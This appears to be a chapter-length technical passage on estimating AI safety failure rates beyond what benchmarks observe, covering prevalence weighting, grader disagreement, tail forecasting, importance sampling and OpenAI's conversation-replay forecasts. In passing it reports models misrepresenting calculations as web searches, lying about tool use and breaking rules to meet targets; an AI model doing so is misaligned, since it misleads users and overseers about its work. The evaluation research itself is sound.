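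One way to link test results to use is to assume that no kind of input is more than *K* times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most *K* times the rate on the test. If *K* is 10, a clean result on 300 items gives an upper limit of 9.9% on the failure rate in use. If users send any kind of input that the test could never include, the assumption fails for every value of *K*.

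Testers more often assume their prompts are harder than anything users will send. This is plausible for requests about weapons when experts have spent weeks looking for ways past the safeguards. It is a poor assumption for failures that need no attacker, such as the "calculator hacking" that Williams and colleagues found in ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages, scoring similarity both by shared words and by meaning. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user messages. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from ordinary chat. Kaur concludes that both sample a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks, but the distance between them is evidence against redundancy.

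A list of harmful requests would be expected to differ from ordinary chat, so this gap is not a defect on its own. AdvBench could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks, as its designers intended. Comparing it with requests from real attackers matters more, but Kaur could not do this because no large public collection of them seems to exist. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

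### Weighting failure rates by prevalence

Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to move from test results towards real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

This is the product *w* × *q* from the formula for the rate in real use, with the failure rate on test prompts used in place of *q*. They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench 2024, and the prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

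The paper's main table has an error. It swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, and their results too, but not their prevalence. Violence therefore appears to be the most frequent problem. The appendix has the right values, and the formula then gives:

| Category | Refusal rate | Queries per 100,000 | Answered harmful queries per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1.1 |
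| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 790 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5,930 | 1,150 |

The failure rate for sexual content is about nine times the rate for self-harm, but the estimated frequency is about 1,000 times as high because queries about sexual content are much more common. An unweighted average of the four refusal rates would not show this difference.

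The last column estimates exposure under strong assumptions. Many queries about sexual content are harmless and a model should answer them, whereas it is supposed to refuse AIR-Bench prompts. The formula also counts every non-refusal as a failure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample. They aim to show that even rough prevalence figures can change how people should interpret a benchmark, rather than to measure risk precisely.

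The 1.1 in the table is also subject to sampling error. The published self-harm rates for all the models are multiples of 1/90, so the test probably had 90 prompts, of which Claude 3 Haiku answered two. The Wilson interval for 2 failures in 90 is 0.6% to 7.7%, so the 1.1 could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.9.

Yu and colleagues also add severity, measured in money. For a platform with 1,000 daily users who send 3.65 million queries a year, they assume that 1% of queries try to get copyrighted text past the safeguards, that the model fails on 0.6% of those attempts, and that 0.2% of failures lead to a legal claim costing $31,591. The expected cost of claims is then about $14,000 a year. The 1% is the share of queries that use any known jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat the safeguards), so it probably overstates the share that seek copyrighted text.

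The figure for the cost of a claim, by contrast, is too low. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the typical award, but the expected loss depends on the ordinary average. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread the paper gives, the ordinary average is about 13 times as large, and the expected loss is nearer $180,000. Most of that loss comes from a few very large awards, as it would for any harm whose worst cases are far worse than the typical one.

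Weighting by exposure can also produce estimates that reflect a product's audience more than the model's behavior. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to teenagers in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated harm was still 14 times as large for OpenAI's model, mainly because ChatGPT has many more teenage users. A health agency could reasonably use that estimate to decide which company to call first, but it shouldn't affect a parent's choice between the two models.

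### Why experts choose the items anyway

Severe harms are too rare for the items to be drawn from real traffic. Self-harm appears in 5 of every 10,000 WildChat queries, so a random sample of 300 would contain an average of 0.15 such queries, and collecting ten would take about 20,000. At Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate, one failure would turn up in about 91,000 queries. For a category that makes up 1 request in 100,000, collecting ten items would take about a million requests, and someone would have to recognize the ten among them.

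Experts can write those ten items in a week. They can also write items about an attack that nobody has tried yet, and they know which details in an answer would really help an attacker.

Random traffic is better than expert-built items for finding failures that no expert listed, and the Good-Turing estimate applies only to random traffic. A developer with access to both should therefore use both and report the results separately. A combined failure rate would average over two unrelated sets of inputs, and would change whenever the developer changed the proportion of each.

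### Whether a category name means the same thing in two benchmarks

Two benchmarks that both have a category called "privacy" may not measure the same thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested this with five benchmarks that all take their categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its grader (the judge model, its instructions and its scoring rule). Then they graded the responses to every set of prompts with every grader, which gave 25 combinations for each of 13 openly available models. Each model answered each prompt only once, so all five graders scored the same responses, and any difference between their scores came from the grading.

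Graders from different benchmarks scored the same responses very differently. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own grader rated 97% of the responses unsafe, compared with about 45% for StrongREJECT's grader and about 12% for JailbreakBench's, which requires specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions grader out of their model comparisons because it hardly distinguished between models.

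Changing the grader typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across graders and 9.9 across sets of prompts. Graders had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), which Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive rather than conclusive. The design also can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of its instructions. Zhang's experiment with HarmBench also suggests that grading matters, because one judge gave very different results under different grading prompts.

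Rankings are a fairer test of agreement, since one grader can be stricter than another and still put the models in the same order. If "fraud" means the same thing everywhere, two benchmarks should rank models more similarly on fraud than one benchmark ranks them on fraud and on its other categories. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

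| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Other categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Four of the ten categories (fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm) met the criterion, each by 0.03 or less. With only 13 models, a margin that small means very little. The gap between correlations of about 0.8 and those of 0.3 or 0.4 is much more convincing.

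Even the high correlations may overstate how well the benchmarks agree. Three of the 13 models had been altered to remove their ability to refuse, and two of those always ranked among the four least safe. Almost any benchmark would rank them near the bottom, which raises the correlation. The models in the middle changed rank much more, and one fine-tuned for finance moved by as many as nine places. Developers choosing between ordinary commercial models are usually comparing models that differ less in safety than these 13.

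Privacy may be difficult to grade because graders differ on how much detail makes a response harmful. One of the prompts that divided them most asks how surveillance cameras or data breaches can be used to obtain private information. Some graders count any substantial explanation as harmful, while others require steps that someone could follow. A request for a phishing email leaves less room for disagreement.

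A single benchmark can also mix different things under one name. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests in four sets of prompts from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Nearly every model passed nearly every item in three of the sets, so those results could hardly distinguish the models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, could still distinguish them.

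Stewart and colleagues then used item response theory to analyze how 81 AI models did on 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest, using a statistical model with a single level of safety for each AI model. The best single-level version gave the hidden results a geometric mean probability of 72%. A version with separate levels for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reached 77%.

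Copyright differed most from the other two levels, correlating with them at 0.45 and 0.60, while they correlated with each other at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it, which has little to do with recognizing danger. Without the copyright items, separating direct from embedded requests still improved the predictions, but only slightly. A quarter of HarmBench is about copyright, so a model can improve its overall score considerably without getting any better at refusing dangerous requests.

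The mixture can also create apparent differences between developers. Among models with the same overall level, those from OpenAI and Anthropic differed significantly on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each of the three levels, only one item still showed a significant difference. They warn that this matching could also hide real differences. The comparison included only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. All the verdicts came from two model judges, and a response passed only if both gave it a perfect score, so another grading rule might give a different structure.

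### Whether benchmarks rank models alike

The largest comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. It groups the safety benchmarks under seven concepts, such as bias and refusal. Benchmarks in the same group often ranked models quite differently. Rankings from benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning agreed more, even across groups.

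The accuracy score from BBQ, a bias test, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, and a company could improve that score by making the model better at reasoning. But the researchers chose the groupings themselves and made them fairly broad, so weak agreement among bias tests may mean that "bias" has several parts, each of which some benchmark measures well.

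Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks: AgentHarm (harmful requests), AgentDojo and InjecAgent (malicious instructions hidden in data the agent reads), and ODCV-Bench (breaking rules to meet a target). They measured how well the benchmarks' model rankings agreed using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For the 11 models that completed every benchmark, *W* was 0.10 (p = 0.94).

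Some of the reversals in ranking are far too large to be sampling error, even though each model faced only 50 items on AgentHarm and about 80 on ODCV-Bench. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest failure rate on AgentHarm (74%) and ODCV-Bench (67%), but the lowest on AgentDojo (40%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate on ODCV-Bench (12%) but failed every case on AgentDojo. A developer who relied on one of these benchmarks could therefore choose a model that ranks last on another.

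But the overall result depends heavily on AgentDojo. Without it, *W* recalculated from the published scores is about 0.57 (p = 0.07), mainly because Grok 4.20 is the least safe of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks. InjecAgent does little to rank the models, since ten of them failed none of its 50 cases and Grok failed one.

The two tests of hidden instructions also give contradictory results. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed 0% of the cases on InjecAgent and 100% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to a real vulnerability, because AgentDojo ranked models similarly in most of its simulated workplaces. The similar rankings don't rule out a setup or scoring problem shared by the workplaces, which is worth checking for when the contrast is this extreme.

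Correlations between benchmarks can be misleading when only a few models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in records of other agents. With seven models, they found a rank correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe. Models that refused harmful tasks also seemed to raise more false alarms. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

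Recognizing danger and refusing to cause it are different skills, so Wang and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as a fault in either benchmark. Two tests that measured the same behavior agreed much better. After adjustment for the models' general knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because only 19 models were compared.

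Gringras estimated the *generalizability coefficient*, which is how much of the variation in models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and other scaffolds, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For four benchmarks on bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and flattery, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. It was low mainly because the models' rankings changed from one benchmark to another.

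Given that interval, the average could be useless or very good. The analysis could use only five models. Dropping the flattery benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, while including data that Gringras had excluded lowered it to 0. Gringras calculates that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the original estimate to about 0.51. The conclusion that nobody should base a release decision on such an average seems right, but the data don't show that the average is worthless.

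The number of models limits all these comparisons in the way that the number of items limits a failure rate. The last column shows how strong a rank correlation between two benchmarks must be to differ significantly from zero:

| Study | Models | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gringras | 5 | 1.00 |
| Wang and colleagues, early comparison | 7 | 0.79 |
| Li and colleagues | 11 | 0.62 |
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | 13 | 0.56 |
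| Wang and colleagues, later comparison | 18 | 0.47 |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 0.27 |

The apparent trade-off among seven models was therefore not significant. These thresholds are also too lenient, because they assume the models are independent. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so they form clusters, just as items from one template do. When Wang and colleagues removed one developer at a time, the correlation, which was +0.02 across all 18 models, ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

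## Estimating failures rarer than the test can observe

A clean result on 300 items is weak evidence about failures much rarer than 1 in 100, however well the items cover the known harms. Engineers who build computers for aircraft have long faced a harder version of this problem. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because it still allows roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

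### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

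Engineers had hoped to shorten this testing by repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the most common faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out. A developer who retrains a model on every failure found in testing should expect both problems.

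Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a failure-free run says about the future. If someone starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, and a program runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If little was known about a system beforehand, a period without failures gives it about an even chance of lasting as long again. Similarly, a model that passes 300 items has about a 50% chance of passing the next 300 and a 3% chance of passing the next 10,000. A much stronger claim has to rest mostly on what people believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider good engineering practice, experience with similar products and mathematical proof as grounds for such belief. They conclude that combining these with testing helps, but not enough for the strictest requirements.

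Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the calculation behind the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring that death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Test driving is therefore impractical for comparing death rates, but a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

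Language models are much faster to test than cars. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10 million requests would take about 30 million responses without a failure, and ChatGPT handles that many requests in less than 20 minutes. Grading the responses is harder, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would raise 300,000 false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same shift in ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was whether the test setup and the program that checked the results could be trusted. They also reject the common reading that their 1993 paper set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit, they say, depends on the system and the evidence available.

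### Extrapolating from near misses

Passing a test doesn't show how close a model came to failing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With randomness turned off, the model responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

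Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They begin by estimating, for each test input, the probability *p* that a response shows the unwanted behavior. They then convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher probability gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Next, they rank the scores. If there are *m* inputs, the *i*-th highest score is roughly the level that a share *i*/(*m* + 1) of all such inputs would exceed. They plot the logarithm of that share, *S*, against the score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

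ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

The riskiest of *n* inputs should have a score that about one input in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives the forecast, which converts back into a probability:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p*(*n*) = e^(−e^(−ψ(*n*)))

(The version printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of *b*.)

Suppose a tester measures these probabilities for the 300 items in the running example and finds that the riskiest item gets an unsafe response once in 1,000 attempts and the tenth riskiest once in 100,000. If the scores between them lie on a straight line, that line has *a* ≈ −4.51 and *b* ≈ −14.42.

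| Number of inputs | Score of the riskiest | Probability of an unsafe response to it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (measured) | −2.44 | 0.001% |
| 300 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 (forecast) | −1.42 | 1.6% |
| 30,000 (forecast) | −0.91 | 8.3% |
| 300,000 (forecast) | −0.40 | 22% |

With one response per item, this test would have a better than 99% chance of finding no unsafe responses. Yet the forecast predicts that the riskiest of 30,000 such inputs would get an unsafe response about one time in twelve. The same line predicts that about one input in 42,000 would get an unsafe response at least 10% of the time.

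### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give false reassurance.

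The misses were probably very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 2,500. The average error was smaller in larger tests, at between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 requests.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can read directly from the model's output probabilities. Measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 by sampling would have taken several hundred thousand responses to a single item. But a model can express the same information in many other ways, so the probability of one sentence is only a stand-in for the risk that matters. In a smaller experiment they did sample real responses, 100 or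 500 for each of 10,000 requests, and the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. That is encouraging, but these forecasts extended no further than 10,000 requests.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of responses needed by sampling from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 responses, they estimated failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

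They then used these estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and used a random 30% of the 7,725 to forecast the worst case in the other 70%. The forecasts were good, but the test was fairly easy because the second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first, and rewordings of the same request were almost certainly in both. The more important result is that rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request and model, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An item's probability is therefore a poor guide to how the model would respond to the same request in other words.

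### Where the forecasts go wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes why these forecasts fail. One cause is chance, since the line is fitted to only ten scores and its slope could easily be off by 30%. In the invented example, the forecast for 30,000 inputs would be 16% instead of 8.3% if the scores rose 30% faster than the fitted line, and 3.4% if they rose 30% slower.

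The line may also bend beyond the range of the test. Jones and colleagues justify a straight line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail follows one of three patterns, only one of which gives a straight line. They expect that one because of an analogy with how language models improve during training, but the analogy is suggestive at best.

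The most serious problem is a rare kind of input that the test doesn't contain. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 uses a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards. A random sample of 300 inputs would miss it 97% of the time, while 100,000 inputs would almost certainly include it. If the sample misses the trick, its ten highest scores contain no information about it, even if they lie on a perfect line, and a better way of fitting the line would not help.

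Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user messages that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. The risk they forecast was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test messages, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by a factor of 5 at best and 246 at worst. These figures are somewhat harsh on the method, because they use the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst, and because ten messages out of 44 are hardly the extreme tail. Larger models were not reliably easier to forecast.

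The errors can also go the other way. In a separate analysis of one small model, forecasts of a similar measure for ten times as many messages than were tested were too low on average when based on 1,000 test messages and too high when based on 5,000 or 25,000, so a developer can't correct the forecasts by adding a fixed safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until the forecasts become accurate. This cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a small model had to keep a password secret. Their first attempts on the toxic messages ruined the models, which then replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of about three and left the model answering normally. They trained only models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training against a risk score can make that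 score a worse measure of safety.

For an expert-built test, the most important assumption is that later inputs come from the same source as the test items. A forecast based on 300 expert-written items applies to the next 30,000 items the same specialists might write, not to 30,000 requests from the public or to attackers who change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes, and their forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Forecasts for single categories would be weaker still, because with ten items per category, the "ten highest scores" would include every score.

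### Oversampling risky inputs and reweighting

The other way to learn more from a few items is to test risky inputs more often than they occur in use, and then correct for having done so. Suppose a filter marks 1% of real requests as risky. A tester draws 150 marked requests and 150 unmarked ones at random. The model fails on 15 of the marked requests and none of the others. The overall failure rate is the weighted sum of the rates in the two groups:

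0.01 × 15/150 + 0.99 × 0/150 = 0.1%

The estimate for the marked requests is fairly precise. The Wilson interval for 15 failures in 150 is 6% to 16%, so these requests contribute between 0.06 and 0.16 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A simple random sample would need about 15,000 requests to measure a rate of 0.1% that precisely.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unmarked requests, which make up 99% of use. The test found no failures in 150 of them, so the upper bound on their failure rate is 2.0%, and the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%. Using unmarked requests for all 300 test items would lower their upper bound only to about 1%. Reducing their possible contribution to the overall rate to 0.1%, the same as that of the marked requests, would take nearly 3,000 unmarked requests without a failure. Without that many, the tester needs other evidence that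 the AI handles unmarked requests safely, such as a reliable judge's verdicts on a much larger sample.

Statisticians call the general method *importance sampling*. Each item gets a weight, which is its probability in real use, *P*, divided by its probability in the test, *Q*. The estimate is

(1/*n*) × Σ (*P*/*Q* for each item that fails)

In this example, a marked request has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and an unmarked one has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. One failure among the unmarked requests would therefore count as much as 99 failures among the marked ones and raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.76%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that in the extreme case, where the test rarely draws from a region that contains many of the real failures, the weights there become enormous and the estimate can collapse, even though the test finds plenty of failures elsewhere.

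A standard precaution is to draw part of the test from ordinary use. If a share λ of the items comes from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 1/λ, so the limit is 2 for a share of one half and 10 for a share of one tenth. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) adds another precaution, dividing the inputs into groups before oversampling within each group. The groups protect the estimate when the scores used to pick risky inputs are unreliable.

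Reweighting works very well when the tester knows every possible input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used templates for school math problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed only in names and numbers. They started with random versions, noted which values appeared in the failures, and drew those values more often in the next round. Failures were highly concentrated, and in one template 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer responses than random sampling for the same precision. It could also distinguish between models that all answered more than 99.9% of the problems correctly.

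However, Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template in which failures were too rare for them to find enough. Their method has to find some failures before it can concentrate on them, so it would do little for a model that showed no failures in testing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start earlier, by examining partly written responses and spending more of the sampling budget on continuing those that seem to be heading toward a failure. But Schwarzer and Niekum point out that causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test, which is a reason to prefer extrapolation for agents that can act on real systems.

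### Why expert-written items usually can't be reweighted

Importance sampling requires both *P* and *Q*, and an expert-written set normally provides neither. Nobody knows the probability that a specialist would write a particular prompt, or how often users send one like it. Many real requests also had no chance of being included, and reweighting the included prompts cannot correct for their absence.

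Weighting the categories by how common they are in use, as Yu and colleagues did, doesn't correct for unrepresentative prompts within a category. Suppose a category makes up 1% of requests, and within it the model fails on 20% of the experts' prompts but only 1% of users' requests. The weighted test result would imply that failures in this category make up 0.2% of all requests, when the true figure is 0.01%. The estimate is too high because the experts picked unusually hard prompts. If they had overlooked something that users often ask, the estimate could be too low.

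Testers can reweight the results if they draw requests at random, for example from logs of real conversations, and record each request's probability of being selected. Specialists can still define the risky group and grade the responses. The sample must still be large enough for the failures in question. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of replaying realistic conversations also loses precision once a behavior is sufficiently rare. If specialists write 3,000 items and testers randomly select 300, the testers can estimate the failure rate on all 3,000, but not the rate in use.

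## Whether test scores predict failures after release

A model's score on expert-written items could help predict how often it will fail in use, even though the items can't show the rate itself. If models that fail more items also fail more often after release, a developer can use the scores to choose between two versions without knowing the failure rate of either. Psychologists call this property *predictive validity*. A school exam has it if students with higher marks do better at university.

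### What a direct test would need

To test whether scores predict failures, researchers would have to record the scores of many models before release, then measure each model's failure rate in real use. The scores have to be recorded first because anyone who already knows which models failed in use can adjust the scoring to match.

The number of models matters because correlations from small panels are very imprecise. For a correlation *r* across *n* models, the usual 95% interval comes from converting *r* to

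*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

then adding and subtracting 1.96/√(*n* − 3) and converting both ends back. With 12 models and a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.83, so the scores could be useless or excellent. With 50 models it would run from 0.26 to 0.68.

Small tests also weaken the observed correlation between scores and failures after release. Suppose models' true failure rates on items like the running example's average 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between models. Chance adds a standard deviation of about 0.8 points to scores from 300 items, so only about 60% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between models. Even if the true rates predicted failures after release perfectly, the scores' correlation with those failures would be only about 0.78, the square root of that share. For a single category of ten items, it would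 be about 0.22.

No study seems to have tested whether scores on a small expert-written safety test predict failures after release. The closest is an OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, which compared several ways of forecasting how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an existing model and removed identifying details. They cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the next model write the reply. Graders built on GPT-5 checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hate, help with violent crime, fabricated facts and lies about tool use. The share of replies with each kind of misbehavior was the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders checked real conversations with that model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases,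 GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

The researchers compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One used "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts when it releases a model, but they cover only nine of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. The other forecast assumed that each kind of misbehavior would occur at the same rate as in the previous model.

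Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. The team registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Replay usually predicted correctly whether a problem would become more or less common. The challenging prompts cover nine kinds of misbehavior. Across the three changes of model, the real rates of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of those cases (92%), and the challenging prompts got it right in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, replay was right in 84% of the cases with a change at least that large.

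The gap between 92% and 54% is less certain than it looks. Replay was right and the challenging prompts wrong in five cases, and the opposite never happened. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.063 for this result, but the test assumes that the 13 cases are independent, and they come from only three changes of model. Including smaller changes narrows the gap, with replay right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

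Three of the five disagreements were about extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no failures for any model:

| Model | Extremism, challenging prompts failed | Extremism, per 100,000 real replies | Hate, challenging prompts failed | Hate, per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0.1 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 2.0 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0.8 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
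| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 4.6 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

The results on extremism were clean even though the real rate changed a lot, as the statistics of clean results would suggest. Excluding extremism, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and replay in 9 of 10.

For hate, the test score rose and fell with the real rate at every release, but the rank correlation between the two across the four models is zero. GPT-5.1, for example, failed almost three times as many of the challenging prompts as GPT-5.4 but had nearly the same real rate. Across the eight kinds of misbehavior with any test failures, the correlation averages about 0.35 and ranges from −0.8 for help with violent crime to 0.8 for self-harm. This average is the closest thing in the study to a direct measure of predictive validity, but with only four models it is compatible with no relationship.

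### Forecasting the rates themselves

Replay's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and misbehavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

However, much of the correlation arises because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 320 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about 5. Any forecast that gets this contrast right will have a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

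The planned statistical test led to the same conclusion. Replay was more accurate than the unchanged rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but not on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This is a real advantage because large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

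The comparison with the challenging prompts was more favorable to replay. Williams and colleagues turned the prompt results into rates by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models. Replay was more accurate than these prompt-based forecasts for 6 of the 9 kinds of misbehavior (p = 0.047). The researchers don't regard this result as confirmatory, because they corrected a mistake in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes. For the forecasts registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

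Estimates based on the challenging prompts were least accurate where GPT-5.4 failed none of those prompts. They put help with non-violent crime at 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 11.4.

Replay's worst error was for calculator hacking, the habit of passing off calculations as web searches. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better forecast. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any remaining error had to come from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team had generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and has since fixed this. Williams and colleagues accept that errors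 of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Better software won't remove all the error, because the real rates change over time. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation probably came from changes OpenAI made to the product during those weeks.

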